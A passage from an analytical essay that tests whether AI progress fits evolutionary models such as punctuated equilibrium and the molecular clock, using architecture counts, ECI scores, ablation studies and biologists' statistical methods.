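| 2.5 | 0.63 | 4.8 |

Spiro's own trend thus accounts for all of the extra variation. The middle curve reproduces the coefficient of 0.53 even if architectures arrive with no randomness. The two peaks are not surprising either. The same curve predicts about 10 architectures in 2017 and 15 in 2021, and Poisson scatter would produce counts at least as high as those observed about 6% and 20% of the time, respectively.

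Spiro reports that the logistic curve explains 99.4% of the variation in the cumulative count, but cumulative counts look smooth even when the yearly counts are not. If no architectures had appeared in odd-numbered years and twice as many as actually did had appeared in even-numbered ones, a logistic curve would still explain about 98% of the variation.

The count also measures the wrong thing. A new architecture corresponds roughly to a new species, so a year with many new architectures would be a burst of new species, whereas punctuated equilibrium concerns how much species change in form. *Approaches to Macroevolution* criticizes the spread of the term to any sudden change in any system and argues for restoring its original meaning.

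Spiro makes a testable prediction. If the ceiling is right, only about 17 more architectures will ever join the list, and later peaks will be smaller than those of 2017 and 2021. But the list could also level off because new designs take time to become well known, or because companies stop publishing the designs of their best models.

### Eras, epochs and the 2024 break

Baciak and colleagues cite the ECI's change of slope in 2024 as independent, quantitative evidence of punctuated equilibrium. That theory predicts little change, then a burst, then little change again. But the ECI was already climbing before the break, and it has not levelled off since.

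The best candidate for stasis is the year GPT-4 spent as the leading model, but even if progress was flat that year, stasis is only the first of the three parts of punctuated equilibrium.

Baciak and colleagues date the ECI break to April 2024, but their latest epoch begins in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview. They call the earlier acceleration a leading indicator and compare it to the fluctuations that precede a phase transition in physics. A break in September would also have supported the theory, so the April date is only a weak test of it.

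Some of their events do not concern the capability frontier. They describe ChatGPT mainly as an innovation in deployment, and their defining event of the current epoch is the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, which cut Nvidia's market value by $589 billion but set no record on the ECI. Such events can transform a market while the frontier continues on its trend.

Baciak and colleagues propose a formal criterion in which a punctuation occurs when the entropy of the distribution of AI systems in use, a measure of how evenly use is spread, rises faster than a critical rate. They have not measured this entropy or set the critical rate, yet they conclude that the DeepSeek release met the criterion. The measure could also miss a large shift in use from one system to another. If one system's share falls from 90% to 10% while its only rival's rises from 10% to 90%, the entropy is the same before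 and after. The entropy rises only during the transition, so sparse data might not show the rise.

Their evidence that change is accelerating resembles the node-density artefact. They divide 1943 to 2017 into four eras, and only the period since then into epochs. The gaps between events shrink from decades to a few years partly because recent history is divided more finely. They also write that the interval from GPT-3 to o1 was less than half that from AlexNet to the Transformer, but the intervals were about 4.3 and 4.7 years.

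They see another burst in the releases around Lunar New Year 2026, which included Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0. They explain that companies expect rivals to launch during the holiday and choose the same weeks. That would make the burst a scheduling habit, and a cluster that returns on the same holiday every year is closer to a regular calendar than to the long stasis and rare change of punctuated equilibrium.

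### Five premises of the molecular clock

The Poisson null for genes rests on several premises, and the comparison with AI needs each of them or a substitute.

| Premise | Genes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages change independently | Animal species that have split rarely exchange genes | Developers read and copy each other's work |
| Theory predicts a constant rate | Neutral theory predicts a rate of u | No known theory predicts a rate per year |
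| Changes come in countable units | A substitution is a single event | A new architecture may be a new principle or a variant |
| Sampling is unrelated to the outcome | Only partly true, since researchers choose what to study | Developers see results before they publish |
| Variation is undirected | Mutations arise whether or not they would help | Researchers try changes that they expect to work |

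Biologists can repeat the test on independent lineages, so 100 species that evolved separately provide 100 counts. Spiro estimates that AI has about 20 major research groups and acknowledges that, unlike biological lineages, they communicate. If the yearly progress of any two groups has a correlation of 0.5, the 20 groups give as much information about the average pace as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent groups.

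The most important difference is that AI has no theory that predicts a rate of progress. Neutral theory predicts a Poisson clock, so biologists who reject the clock learn something about the theory. Rejecting a constant rate of AI progress does not test any comparable theory. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that deep learning has few theories that predict reliably far beyond the conditions in which researchers developed them.

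Nguyen counts scaling laws as an exception, but these relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, not to time. In the law that Baciak and colleagues quote, error is proportional to size^(−0.076), so a tenfold increase in size cuts the error by 16%. If models grew tenfold every two years, the error would fall by 16% every two years. If developers then spent more and models grew tenfold every year, the error would fall by 16% every year. A constant rate of progress would therefore depend on constant growth in investment, which no law of nature guarantees.

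The choice of unit can change the result of the test. If every architecture on Spiro's list had two named versions, each count would double, the variance would quadruple and the index of dispersion would rise from 2.7 to 5.4. Merging architectures into pairs would lower the index to about 1.35, which is consistent with a constant rate. Biologists face a milder form of this problem because a substitution at one site is a natural unit.

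Sampling is imperfect in biology too, and directional fossil series are suspected of being overrepresented. But animals have no control over when they fossilise, whereas AI developers can delay a disappointing model, and authors are more likely to name and promote a design that works. Nguyen adds that AI researchers use the same benchmarks to measure systems and to improve them, so the measurements also influence the systems being measured.

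Baciak and colleagues acknowledge that technology, unlike evolution, involves deliberate design and strategic intent. Directed effort could make progress less even, because researchers who rush to extend a new idea will produce a cluster of related designs, or more even, because those who abandon a stalled approach will shorten the quiet periods.

### Does the landscape matter more than the search?

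Spiro answers the objection about directed variation by arguing that the statistics of evolution depend mainly on the fitness landscape, the map from possible designs to how well they work. On this view, if good designs are few and scattered in similar ways in technology and biology, engineers and blind mutation should leave similar patterns.

The evidence comes from 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers removed or changed one component of an AI system and measured the effect. In the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, performance got worse in 68%, changed little in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms Spiro uses for comparison, only 3% to 5% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher figure for AI to directed search and argues that the shape of the distribution is still the same.

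That match is weaker than it sounds. For most organisms, Spiro had only summary statistics and generated artificial data from them. Spiro places the AI value of one shape parameter within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but the value is 0.65. The share of beneficial changes also depends on how Spiro collected the experiments. It was 0% among those chosen by hand and 15% among those a language model extracted from papers.

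Random changes to software also have a skewed distribution of effects with heavy tails. Spiro therefore concedes that any system built from modules could produce the matching shape, and relies on three patterns together: the effects of changes, the growth in the number of architectures, and repeated inventions of the same idea. But a smooth trend explains the yearly counts, and repeated inventions are not independent when researchers read each other's papers.

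The distribution of effects also doesn't determine the dates of changes. If developers made changes at a constant rate and a few had enormous effects, the dates would still follow a Poisson process. Wilke's simulations give a direct reason to doubt that the landscape alone determines timing. The index of dispersion fell towards 1 as the product of mutation rate and population size increased. Both are properties of the search, so changing the search was enough to remove the overdispersion.

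The landscape can still contribute to bursts. *Innovation in viruses* simulated 1,800 evolutionary histories. A series of bursts fitted 1,043 of them best, a smooth curve fitted 253 best, and 504 showed no trend. Either internal events or changes in the environment could set off a burst. Like Yin and Wang's model, these simulations support Spiro's view that a landscape can produce bursts, but they do not establish that AI had any.

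### Methods that work without the theory

An analyst can use biologists' statistical methods without believing that AI evolves like a species. Hunt's comparison is a good example because none of its models serves as the null hypothesis.

Directional change has an Akaike weight above 0.99 against a random walk without drift on the 13 ECI gains between o1-mini and GPT-6 Astra, ignoring measurement error. The ECI record therefore follows the pattern that Hunt found least often in fossils. Hunt notes that this rarity supports a key claim of punctuated equilibrium, but the ECI record doesn't provide similar support in the case of AI.

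The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a record can only rise, so even a random walk without drift would produce a rising series of records. Hunt's models suit a series that includes disappointing results as well, such as the results of every main model from one company.

Measurement error causes another difficulty. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) shows that when fossil measurements have realistic errors, estimates of the variance of the steps are often negative, which is impossible for a true variance. The ECI has the same problem. A 90% interval six points wide implies an error SD of about 1.8 points per score. If errors are independent, they alone should give the gains a variance of about 6.7 around the average pace. The observed variance is only 2.5, so subtracting the error variance leaves a negative number. Neighbouring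 scores probably share some of their error, but the data are too noisy to show how much capability itself fluctuates.

Biologists also have a model that combines steady change with bursts. *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* describes clocks in which each branch of the tree has gradual change and a sudden "spike" at its start. A simple version for AI is

gain = pace × time since the last record + spike.

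Fitting this model to the same 13 gains gives a pace of 8 points a year and a spike of 1.1 points per record. The spike's standard error is 1.0, so its true value could easily be zero. The estimate is also probably too high, because every record brings some gain, even when it comes soon after the last one.

A single process can produce bursts without separate fast and slow periods. *Inferring ancestral states without assuming neutrality or gradualism* uses such a process, with steps drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so most changes are small and a few are very large. An analyst could compare this model with a regime-switching model before concluding that the history of AI has distinct eras.

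Finally, biologists can count events per lineage instead of per year. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* found that directional changes among mammals accumulated almost exponentially. The number of lineages grew just as fast, so the rate per lineage was nearly constant, at about 0.125 events. Dividing Spiro's yearly counts by the number of active research groups would show whether 2017 and 2021 were unusually inventive years or more people were designing architectures.
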